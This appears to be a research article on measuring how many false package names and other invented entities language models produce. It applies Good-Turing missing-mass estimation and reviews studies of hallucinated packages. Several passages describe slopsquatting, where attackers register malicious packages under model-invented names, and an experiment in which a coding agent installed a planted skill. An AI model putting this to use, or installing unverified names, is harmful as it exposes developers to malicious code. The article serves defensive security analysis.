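# Estimating how many false entities a language model can invent

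## Invented entities and the samples used to count them

When asked for a software library, a scientific article or a legal precedent, a language model sometimes gives an ordinary-looking name that refers to nothing. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a broad term that also covers wrong dates and faulty summaries. The term "invented entity" is narrower and means a named thing that a model presents as real but that did not exist when the model named it. Researchers can count invented names and tell whether two of them are the same, which they cannot do with most other errors.

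A fabricated reference might credit a real epidemiologist with a nonexistent article in a real journal, with volume and page numbers. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on an invented court decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT had supplied.

Software gives the tidiest examples. Programmers build on packages, bundles of reusable code that they download from a public registry: PyPI for the language Python, npm for JavaScript. A one-line install command fetches whatever the registry holds under a given name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes a request for a tool that draws a diagram of an existing database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended `@dbml/sql-to-dbml` and added a link to its npm page, but npm has no such package. In another answer Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which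 does not exist, and on the next line `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. A reader of the code has no way to tell which is which without looking them up. (Both false names sit in namespaces that already have owners, so no outsider can register them.)

A program can check thousands of package names in an afternoon because a registry is a complete list of its packages. Nobody keeps one complete list of articles or court judgments. Registries change from day to day, so the definition specifies a moment in time. Churilov counts a name as real if its package was already in the registry when the model answered, and as invented if the package appeared only later.

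In software, an invented name is also a security risk. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model programming questions, note which package names in its answers do not exist, and register malicious packages under those names. If a developer later asks a similar question and the model produces the same name, the install command runs the attacker's code instead of failing. This attack is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular packages.

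In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) got the coding agent Claude Code to install a skill published under a name it had invented. Skills are small bundles of instructions that an AI agent can download to learn a task. The researchers picked a name that Claude Code kept inventing in reply to one question and published a harmless placeholder under it. When they asked the question again, the agent recommended the skill, and when they told it to install the skill, it found and installed their copy.

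An attacker gains little by registering a package name that a model invents once in a million answers, but a name that recurs whenever somebody asks a common question will steadily bring in victims. The number of invented names limits what a defender can do. A registry could reserve two thousand of them in advance without much trouble, but ten million would be much harder, and it can't reserve names that nobody has seen yet. Checking that a name exists in the registry doesn't solve the problem either, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!*, because the name will pass the check once the attacker has registered it.

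### How a model's output is drawn

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. A package name usually takes several tokens, so the probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a name's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, it comes up in 9% of the runs that reach that point. If the last token is instead one with probability 0.001, the resulting name comes up in about one in 2,200 of those runs. Because the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, a great many such rare names are possible.

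A setting called temperature reshapes the probabilities before each draw. At temperature $T$, a token whose original probability was $p_i$ gets

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives one token 90% and the only other candidate 10%, the split becomes roughly 98.8 to 1.2 at $T = 0.5$ and 75 to 25 at $T = 2$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy decoding with its ordinary random setting,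 a temperature of 1.0 with top-k at 50.

Two runs of the same prompt can differ because the model samples each token, and one different token early on can change the probabilities of all later ones. For this reason, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, ran each of their programming tasks three times when looking for outdated versions of real packages. On ten Java-ecosystem tasks, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose an outdated version in six on the first run, seven on the second and six on the third. Invented names also vary between runs, though some recur in run after run.

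Most of the evidence suggests that cautious sampling settings do not remove invented names. When Spracklen and colleagues varied the temperature of OpenAI's models, the share of package names that were invented rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then climbed steeply, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. Restricting the choice of tokens with top-k, top-p and a similar cut-off raised the share a little. Yuan and colleagues also saw little change in the rate for skill names between 0 and 1, but the names themselves changed. For one troubleshooting skill, GLM-4.5 produced four different false names across the temperatures and never the real one. At ordinary settings, temperature seems to affect which names a model invents more than how often it invents one, so any count of distinct names has to take it into account.

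### Two studies of invented package names

Spracklen and colleagues presented the largest count so far at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, but the 16 models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are old by the standards of the field. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 were open models such as CodeLlama, Mistral and DeepSeek Coder. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript. Each of these 30 tests used 19,200 prompts, for a total of 576,000 code samples. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the rest, the researchers took descriptions of the most downloaded packages and had another model, Llama 2, turn each into a coding task.

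Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways, because an import statement does not identify the package a module came from, and the two often have different names. They extracted names from any install commands in the output, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and separately gave the model the original question and asked which packages would be useful. They compared every name with lists of all PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024.

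The models' output contained 2.23 million mentions of packages, counting each repeat of a name. Of these mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were of invented packages, with 205,474 distinct names among them. OpenAI's models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in Python (3.59%), and CodeLlama 7B had the highest in JavaScript (nearly 36%).

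Only 8,896 of the invented mentions, about 2%, came from install commands (own calculation from the published counts for each model). The other 98% were answers to a direct request for a list of packages, which the open models gave at a temperature of 0.01, very close to greedy decoding. The study included this request because a developer who hits an error may well make it. But the total of 205,474 reflects what these models produce when asked directly for package names, and is not a count of false names in ordinary generated code.

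In late April 2026, Churilov gave nearly the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 answers. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import statements in those answers, and later rechecked every candidate name against the live registries. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, uses the rechecked results and replaces all earlier figures.

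By that count, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's models had about the same rate two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the one model with openly available weights, no longer differed much from the others, at 4.8%. The rate also varied with the prompts. It was 2% to 3% for questions from Stack Overflow and about 5% for tasks written by Llama 2.

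The ranking also depends on whether mentions or answers are counted. When answers were counted, the share with at least one invented name ranged from 2.2% to 3.4%, and GPT-5.4-mini moved from worst to best. This was helped by the nearly one-third of prompts on which it declined or returned no usable code, since those answers contained no invented names.

Across all five models, Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, 1,746 for Python and 536 for JavaScript. The older study found 205,474, but its sample contains 69 times as many invented mentions as Churilov's, which has 6,363 (own addition of the counts per model). A count of distinct names grows with the sample, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a pace that depends on how many names there are to find and how unevenly they occur. The two studies also differ in their models and in how they collected names. We can't tell from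 the two counts alone whether the newer models have fewer false names to draw on or whether Churilov sampled them less.

There seems to be no published rate of invented package names for models released since April 2026. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that autumn, but they measured outdated package versions and built their tasks around the ten most downloaded packages of each ecosystem, where models are probably least likely to invent names. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a September benchmark of 17 models, opens with requests in which the user supplies a nonexistent package name. One of these requests drew a confident false answer from 16 of the 17 models. Going along with a false name is dangerous, but the names users supply are a different population from those models come up with themselves. Yuan and colleagues counted 5,669 distinct names that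 models came up with across 15,000 prompts and 12 combinations of model and software, but these were names of skills, not packages. Their rates, which average about 36%, are also shares of distinct names, so they cannot be compared with a share of mentions.

### Counting names by how often they appear

The totals of 440,445 mentions and 205,474 names give an average of 2.1 mentions per name, but little information about how the mentions were distributed. Nearly every name could have appeared twice, or most could have appeared once and a few could have appeared thousands of times. These two cases would lead to very different estimates of how many names remain unseen. Spracklen and colleagues withheld the list of names from the public so that attackers could not use it, and their paper does not give the number of names that appeared exactly once.

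Counting invented entities from a sample of a model's output poses the same problem as counting species from a limited catch. Ecologists summarise the catch by its frequency counts: f1 is the number of species seen exactly once, f2 the number seen exactly twice, and so on. The same definitions apply to invented entities, with names in place of species and mentions in place of animals. An entity seen exactly once in the sample is called a singleton.

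Suppose a model mentions packages 20,000 times and 5% of those mentions are of packages that don't exist, which is close to the top of Churilov's range. Suppose also that these 1,000 mentions contain 300 different names, distributed as follows.

| Times a name appears | Number of names | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 (f1) | 180 |
| 2 | 45 (f2) | 90 |
| 3 | 20 (f3) | 60 |
| 4 | 12 (f4) | 48 |
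| 5 | 8 (f5) | 40 |
| 10 | 30 (f10) | 300 |
| 40, 50, 56, 60 and 76 | 5 (one each) | 282 |
| Total | 300 | 1,000 |

Singletons make up 60% of the names in this sample, and they are the best clue to what it missed. If the mentions are independent draws, a name that accounts for one in every thousand invented mentions has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not appearing in a sample of a thousand. For a name ten times as common, that chance is below one in 20,000. So there are probably few unseen names about as common as the 30 that appeared ten times, but there are likely to be many about as common as the 180 singletons.

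The same reasoning applies to the published studies. Spracklen and colleagues saw 205,474 invented names, but that count doesn't measure how many more the same models would have produced with more sampling.

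## What a total number of invented entities can mean

If a model samples without restriction from its own probabilities, the total number of false package names it would ever produce depends almost entirely on which strings a registry accepts as names. Treating a count like 205,474 as the first part of that total therefore means comparing it with a number that hardly depends on the model.

### The argument against a grand total

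At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, even where the token makes no sense, because an exponential is never zero. The probability of a whole install command, including the package name, is a product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. For any string that a registry would accept as a name, there is therefore a probability $p > 0$ that an answer tells the user to install it.

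Suppose the model gives $N$ independent answers. The string is missing from all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, even if $p$ is tiny. With enough answers, the model recommends every possible name, and hardly any of those names belong to real packages. Churilov puts the number of registered names at about 4.2 million on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, while lower-case letters and digits alone can form 3.7 quadrillion strings of ten characters. A careful model and a careless one would therefore end up with nearly the same total of invented names.

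If nothing limits the length of a name, there is no finite total. *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* states the general rule that when infinitely many values have positive probability, the number of distinct values in a sample increases without bound as the sample grows.

"Sooner or later" can be a very long time, though. At a billion answers a day, a name with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ years to appear on average. (Computers also store probabilities with limited precision and may round one that small down to zero.) *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theory of how AI systems make discoveries by generating and checking candidates, distinguishes everything a model could produce from its "effective support", the things it has a non-negligible chance of producing on the available computing budget. The effective support is much more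 useful to know, but its size depends on the budget.

### What if the software excludes unlikely tokens?

Many systems don't sample this freely. Top-k and top-p sampling set the probability of excluded tokens to zero, which rules out most of those quadrillions of strings but still leaves many. With k at 50, up to 125,000 three-token names are possible at a single point in an answer, and up to 312.5 million five-token names.

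The set of permitted tokens also changes with the prompt. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines it as depending on all the preceding text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example with the older model GPT-2, which assigns 96% to "is" after "My name". With top-p at 0.95, "is" becomes the only permitted next token, and reasonable words such as "was" are excluded. After a vaguer opening, the probabilities are more spread out and many more tokens are permitted. Rewording a question can therefore make an excluded package name possible again.

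Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, apart from small numerical effects. When Djire and colleagues ran it three times on the same prompts, the share of invented packages did not vary. Repeating those prompts would reveal nothing new, but adding prompts would reveal more invented packages, and nobody can list every question a programmer might type.

Software can even reduce the total to zero in one part of the output. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects install commands as the model writes them. Within a package name, the program blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a name on an approved list, and it allows the name to end only when it exactly matches an entry. With this program, the five models tested produced no invented names in install commands, and it added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. It does not restrict import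 statements or ordinary prose. The same model weights can therefore allow quadrillions of possible false names in install commands or none, depending on the software that picks the tokens.

### Quantities that can be defined

A count of invented names requires a stated sampling frame, which consists of the model version, settings, tools and distribution of prompts that produce the outputs. Within a frame, each possible invented name $i$ has a definite probability $p_i$ of appearing in the response to a randomly drawn prompt.

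Richness is the number of names with $p_i > 0$. This is the grand total again, now tied to a frame.

The threshold count is the number of names with $p_i \geq t$, for some stated probability $t$. The probabilities $p_i$ add up to $m$, the average number of different invented names in a response, so the count is always finite and can be at most $m/t$. Churilov's 6,363 invented mentions in 199,840 answers come to 0.032 per answer. Across that mix of models and prompts, at most about 3,200 names can have a probability of 1 in 100,000 or higher (own calculation), but there could be any number of rarer names.

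The horizon count is the number of distinct invented names expected in $N$ future responses:

$$D(N) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^N\right]$$

Each term is the chance that name $i$ appears at least once, and their sum is the expected number of distinct names. This holds even if some names tend to appear together, but the formula assumes that the responses are independent draws from the frame.

If $q_i$ is the share of all invented mentions that go to name $i$, the missing mass is the sum of $q_i$ over the names that have not yet appeared in the sample. It is the chance that the next invented mention has a new name, and singletons provide a way to estimate it. Whether a name is new depends on the record it is compared with. Avestimehr and colleagues distinguish what is new to the current batch from what has never appeared in any batch. A registry that has a list from last year will care about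 the second.

The following hypothetical frame shows how far apart these numbers can be. In it, 3.1% of responses contain exactly one invented name, and the rest contain none.

| Probability per response | Number of names | Expected in 1,000 responses | In 100,000 | In 10 million | In 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
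| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 100 | 9,950 | 632,121 |
| Total | 1,001,011 | 18.3 | 743 | 10,961 | 633,132 |

A name with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of appearing at least once in 1,000 responses, so about 6.3 of ten such names should appear on average.

The richness of this frame is 1,001,011, but its threshold count is only 11 at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 1,011 at 1 in 100,000. After 10 million responses, an observer should have seen about 1% of the names, but the missing mass is only about 3% because the million rarest names together account for 0.1 of the 3.1 percentage points.

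A sample also gives very little information about how large richness might be. Suppose we replace the million rarest names with a billion names that are each a thousand times rarer. Richness rises almost a thousandfold, but the expected count after 100,000 responses is still 743. In both versions, about 100 of the rarest names turn up, nearly always once each, so the samples would look the same.

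The horizon count avoids this problem by covering a fixed amount of use, but the result depends on the amount chosen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can give only safe responses in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In the made-up frame, a test of 1,000 responses would find about 18 names, while a million users asking ten questions each would together see nearly 11,000.

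### What a long tail does to the count

Real frequencies rarely fall into four groups. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item at rank $r$ has probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. If invented names followed this law with $\alpha = 2$, the name at rank $r$ would have probability $c/r^2$ for a constant $c$. A name is expected to appear at least once in $N$ responses if $Nc/r^2 \geq 1$, which holds for ranks up to $\sqrt{cN}$. Most of these names will appear. Rarer names add a similar number, so the number of distinct names found grows as the square root of $N$.

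For other values of $\alpha$ above 1, the count grows as $N^{1/\alpha}$. In the general theory, long-run growth depends on how fast the threshold count rises as the threshold approaches zero. *Asymptotic behavior of the number of distinct values in a sample* (2021) traces this theory to a 1967 paper by Karlin. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects the main results.

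Under square-root growth, 100 times the sampling gives 10 times the names. A study that found 300 names in 10,000 responses would find 3,000 in a million and 30,000 in 100 million. The curve keeps rising, but it can easily look as if it is about to level off, because the last 100,000 of a million responses add only about 5% to the list. Extending the sample to four million responses would double the list.

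Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law. A text of $N$ words contains roughly $CN^{\eta}$ distinct words, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the law follows from Zipf's law under mild assumptions and typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which growth slows further. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) compares medical abstracts with imitations written by GPT-Neo, an early family of open models. The imitations also followed the law, but their vocabulary grew faster, mostly because of words that occurred only once. The larger models came closer to the human pattern.

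Those results are about words, and there seems to be no published measurement of the exponent for invented package names. Even a good fit on 10,000 responses would not guarantee the same exponent at 100 million. Square-root growth is best treated as a warning that a curve can flatten and still rise without limit.

### Temperature and decoding

In theory, temperature should have a strong effect on the tail. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that, within a given context, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens approximately follow Zipf's law. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ changes the exponent from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/T$, so halving the temperature doubles the exponent. If whole names responded in the same way, an exponent of 2 would become 4, and 100 times as many samples would give only about 3 times as many distinct names. This assumption is doubtful,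 because a name usually takes several tokens and prompts differ. But *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018), which used an older type of neural network and the novels of Dickens, found a shift in the same direction for whole words, whose frequencies fell faster with rank at lower temperatures.

The measurements of package names mostly concern how often models invent them, rather than how many they can invent in total. Spracklen and colleagues found that the rate of invention in OpenAI's models rose steeply above a temperature of 1, but the rise was much smaller for GPT-4, which reached 8.9% at the maximum temperature, than for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the top of that range they named more false packages than real ones.

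Spracklen and colleagues expected tighter cut-offs to lower the rate because they thought false names came from unlikely tokens. The rate rose slightly instead, and another of their experiments suggests why. They took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. Of the false names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% in none. A name that reappears every time is probably close to the model's first choice, so excluding unlikely tokens won't remove it. Tight settings should remove many of the one-off names, which would reduce the number of distinct names more than the rate.

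The number of invented mentions can also change much more than the rate. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models, and in Python greedy decoding lowered the invented share from 24.7% to 19.3%. The models also named far fewer packages with greedy decoding, so the number of invented mentions fell by more than half, from about 19,800 to about 9,200 (own calculation). The effect varied between models, and for the smallest DeepSeek model the invented share rose from 35.6% to 44.3%.

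### Registry lookups and web search

If an agent checked every package name in the registry and dropped those it couldn't find, the only invented names it would recommend would be ones that somebody had since registered. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov collected, 25 had been registered about six months later.

Tools have had mixed results. Djire and colleagues added five relevant registry entries to each prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Averaged over all eight models and four programming languages, the invented share fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. For JavaScript, however, it rose in seven of the eight models, including from 33.7% to 60.9% in Google's Gemma 1B. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or the way they searched it.

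Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, found that the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented roughly half as many package names as plain models did. The code editor Cursor, connected to live documentation and web search, did better still, but it sometimes offered Python users the name of a JavaScript package it had found in its searches, so a search tool can also introduce false names. The evidence is thin. Park ran only ten tasks by hand and chose the ten on which the plain models had done worst, so some improvement was likely even without better tools.

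There seems to be no large count of invented package names from agents with live registry access, but there is one for web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links cited by ten systems, most of them with web search. They classed a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, 3% to 13% of the links were invented. (Some may have been real pages that the archive missed.)

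The total depends on how many items a model produces as well as how often it invents them. With ordinary web search, 4.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were invented, compared with 13.3% in its "deep research" mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. The long reports also contained seven times as many links, so deep research mode produced about 15 invented links per question and ordinary search produced fewer than one (own calculation). *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found that the number requested had no consistent effect on the rate of false references, so longer lists should contain more of them.

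Checking helped a great deal when the model used the checker well. Rao and colleagues gave three models from 2025 a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, the share had been 16%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

### Which number to ask for

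The total that matters to an attacker is a threshold count, the number of names that come up often enough to be worth registering. If a model answers a million programming questions a day, a name with a probability of 1 in 100,000 comes up ten times a day. Churilov estimates that a search for such names as large as his own costs about $1,160 in model fees, and registration is free.

The horizon count over a year of use is the number of names a registry would have to reserve to block every invented name that users are likely to meet. The registry should also ask what share of invented mentions a shorter list would cover. In the made-up frame, reserving the 1,011 most common names would cover 97% of invented mentions, and covering the other 3% would require reserving another million names.

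A developer needs to know the chance that the next answer contains a false name that their security software doesn't already list, and has little use for any total. That chance is the rate of invention multiplied by the missing mass. With those 1,011 names on a blocklist, it is 3.1% times about 3.2%, or about one answer in a thousand.

An evaluator comparing two models needs their horizon counts for the same number of responses to the same prompts, generated with the tools users will have.

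## The chance that the next invented entity is new

A developer who blocks every false name found so far will still miss invented mentions whose names nobody has recorded yet. The share of future invented mentions with such names is called the missing mass. A single division gives a good estimate of this share from a sample, even though the sample contains none of those names.

### Setting one mention aside

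The worked sample is the hypothetical set of 1,000 mentions of invented entities, covering 300 names, 180 of them seen once. We want to know the chance that the 1,001st mention will have a name outside those 300. Since we don't have that mention, we set aside the 1,000th and look for its name among the other 999. If the name isn't there, it was new when the 1,000th mention arrived.

One check of this kind gives only a yes or a no. But if the mentions are independent draws from the same distribution, their order carries no information, and any of the 1,000 could just as well have come last. So we can set each mention aside in turn and run the same check. If its name appeared at least twice in the sample, we will still find it among the rest. If it appeared once, we won't. The check therefore comes out as "new" exactly 180 times, once for each singleton, and the estimate is

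$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{180}{1000} = 18\%.$$

The other 82% is the coverage by probability, the estimated share of future invented mentions whose names are already on the list. In this example, 5% of package mentions are invented, so the chance that the next package mention, real or invented, is a new false name is 5% of 18%, or 0.9%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, repeat I. J. Good's account of how Alan Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma code. Part of the key was a three-letter sequence, which the operator chose from a book that listed all of them in random order. People tend to open a book at the same places, such as a crease in the binding, so operators chose some sequences repeatedly. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the codebreakers had already seen the current sequence.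 Good worked with him during the war and published the analysis in 1953, with Turing's permission.

Linguists later adopted the method. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) applies it to the patterns of consonants and weak vowels that occur between two full vowels in a database of spoken English. The database contains 30,902 such stretches of speech, and 120 patterns occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 120/30,902, or 0.39%, so about 39 of the next 10,000 stretches should have a pattern that is not in the database. Some of those 39 may share the same new pattern. Similarly, about 180 of the next 1,000 invented mentions in the worked sample should have names that are not on the list, but those mentions would contain fewer than 180 different names.

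Gale and Sampson also point out that the method does not give the number of unseen species, which here means how many names share the missing 18%.

### Why it works for false names alone

A given invented mention has name $i$ with probability $q_i$, that name's share of all invented mentions, and the other $n-1$ mentions all have other names with probability $(1-q_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up the names gives the expected value of the estimate:

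$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is also the expected missing mass after $n-1$ mentions, because each name contributes its share $q_i$ if it is absent from all of them. So the estimate is, on average, exactly right for a sample one mention smaller. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace the estimator's form and properties to this identity.

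Each name has its own term in the sum, so the identity still holds if we start from all package mentions, real and invented, and drop the terms for real packages. In the worked sample, 180 of the 20,000 package mentions were of false names that appeared only once, so the chance that the next package mention is a new false name is 180/20,000, again 0.9%. We leave out real packages that appeared once. If there were 1,500 of them and we included them, we would get 1,680/20,000, or 8.4%, which is the chance that the next package of any kind is new. That figure doesn't help someone defending against false packages.

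This version also saves work because only the names that appeared once need registry lookups. To express the result as a share of invented mentions (the 18%), an evaluator has to check the other names too.

### Names seen once or twice

The same method corrects the shares of names already on the list. If we set aside one mention of a name that appeared twice, that name appears once in the remaining mentions. Such names account for 90 of the 1,000 mentions, so the mention we set aside has a name seen once in the rest in 90 of 1,000 cases. We therefore estimate that the singletons together will make up 9% of future mentions, half their share of the sample. In general, the estimated future share of all names seen $k$ times, taken together, is $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$.

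| Times a name appeared | Share of mentions in the worked sample | Estimated share of future invented mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 5 or more | 62.2% | 58.2% |

Adding all 180 singletons to a blocklist would therefore stop about 9% of future invented mentions. A rare name needs some luck to appear in a sample, so the rare names that do appear look more common than they are. In an extreme example from McAllester and Schapire, every word in a large sample occurs just once. Those words make up the entire sample, but their true total probability is almost certainly close to zero.

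The formula breaks down for some higher counts. In the worked sample, thirty names appeared ten times and none appeared eleven times, so the formula estimates the thirty names' future share as zero, which is absurd. Gale and Sampson handle such gaps by fitting a straight line to the frequency counts on logarithmic scales and using the line instead of the raw counts. The missing mass doesn't need this smoothing, because the only frequency count it uses is f1, which is usually the largest.

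### How far off the estimate can be

The estimate is slightly too high on average because it estimates the chance after 999 mentions rather than 1,000. McAllester and Schapire show that the average excess equals the singletons' expected total probability divided by $n$, so it can't be more than $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 mentions. The singletons in the worked sample account for an estimated 9% of future mentions, so the excess is about 0.009 percentage points.

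Chance matters far more. Another 1,000 mentions from the same model would contain a different number of singletons, and they would also miss different names, so the quantity we are trying to estimate would change too. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, work out the average squared error. For large samples it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{2f_2}{n} + \frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right].$$

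With 180 singletons and 45 names seen twice, this comes to 0.00024. Its square root, a typical error, is 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the missing mass in the worked sample should lie between about 15% and 21%.

Rajaraman and colleagues also look for the distribution that makes the error largest. A population of equally common names, with about 1.17 names for every mention in the sample, produces nearly the largest error. In the worst case, the typical error at 1,000 mentions is about 2.5 points. They prove that any other method has a typical error of at least 1.6 points for some distribution, so a better formula could not improve the worst case by much.

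An evaluator who has to sign off on a product may want a guarantee and not a typical error. McAllester and Schapire were the first to prove one that holds for every distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{missing mass} \le \frac{f_1}{n} + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and 1,000 mentions, the last term is 29 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only that the missing mass for the worked sample is at most 47%. At 40,000 mentions, the last term shrinks to 4.6 points.

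McAllester and Schapire have a second theorem that limits the error in both directions, but it is much looser. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the average squared error gives a better two-sided limit, because large errors must be rare if the average squared error is small. The table compares these limits in percentage points. Its second and last rows leave out small terms that shrink faster than $1/n$.

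| | 1,000 invented mentions | 40,000 invented mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible average excess | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Typical error in the worst case | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence (McAllester and Schapire) | +29 | +4.6 |
| Two-sided limit at 95% confidence (McAllester and Schapire) | no information | ±43 |
| Two-sided limit at 95% confidence (from the squared error) | ±11 | ±1.8 |

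The gap between 2.5 and 29 comes mostly from the proof method. McAllester and Schapire cover every possible distribution by adding up several worst cases that could hardly all occur together. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) has since derived a sharp upper bound that holds with high probability.

A sample of 40,000 invented mentions is large but feasible. At the rate in Churilov's study, collecting 1,000 mentions would take about 31,000 answers, and collecting 40,000 would take about 1.26 million. With the same mix of models, the 1.26 million answers would cost roughly $7,300 (own calculation from the cost of that study).

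All of these limits assume that mentions are independent. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, and Gale and Sampson advise users of the method to consider whether the departure is serious. For example, if a model tends to repeat an invented name within an answer, a name that appears in only one answer is mentioned more than once and doesn't count as a singleton, so the estimate is too low.

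### Can a better formula help?

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, remove nearly all of the bias. They show that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected frequency counts, and they turn this into an estimator with alternating signs:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} - \frac{f_2}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{f_3}{\binom{n}{3}} - \dots$$

The term $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs that can be formed from $n$ mentions, $\binom{n}{3}$ is the number of triples, and so on. These numbers are huge, so the corrections are tiny. For the worked sample, the formula gives 17.99% instead of 18%. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially with the size of the sample, but Lee and Böhme found that the two estimators had about the same average squared error. This is because most of the error in both comes from chance variation.

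Lee and Böhme's second idea is to reduce the squared error directly. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, each of which gives a different estimator. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the best, to search for the version with the smallest estimated squared error on the sample at hand. In tests on six artificial distributions, each with 200 classes, the estimators it found had about 80% of the squared error of f1/n. Each search took about seven minutes.

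Cutting the squared error by a fifth cuts the typical error by only about a tenth. The same gain in the worked sample would lower its typical error from 1.5 points to 1.4. The gain was also least reliable in the case most like invented names, where the frequencies followed Zipf's law and the sample had half as many draws as there were classes. In that case, the new estimators' squared error averaged 103% of the old, although the median was 85%. For most purposes f1/n is accurate enough, and an evaluator with spare time would gain more from collecting extra answers.

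### When the missing mass is small

An error of 1.5 points is tolerable when the estimate is 18% but would make an estimate of 0.1% worthless. The error tends to shrink along with the missing mass, but Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can get within, say, 10% of the true value for every distribution, even as the data grows without limit.

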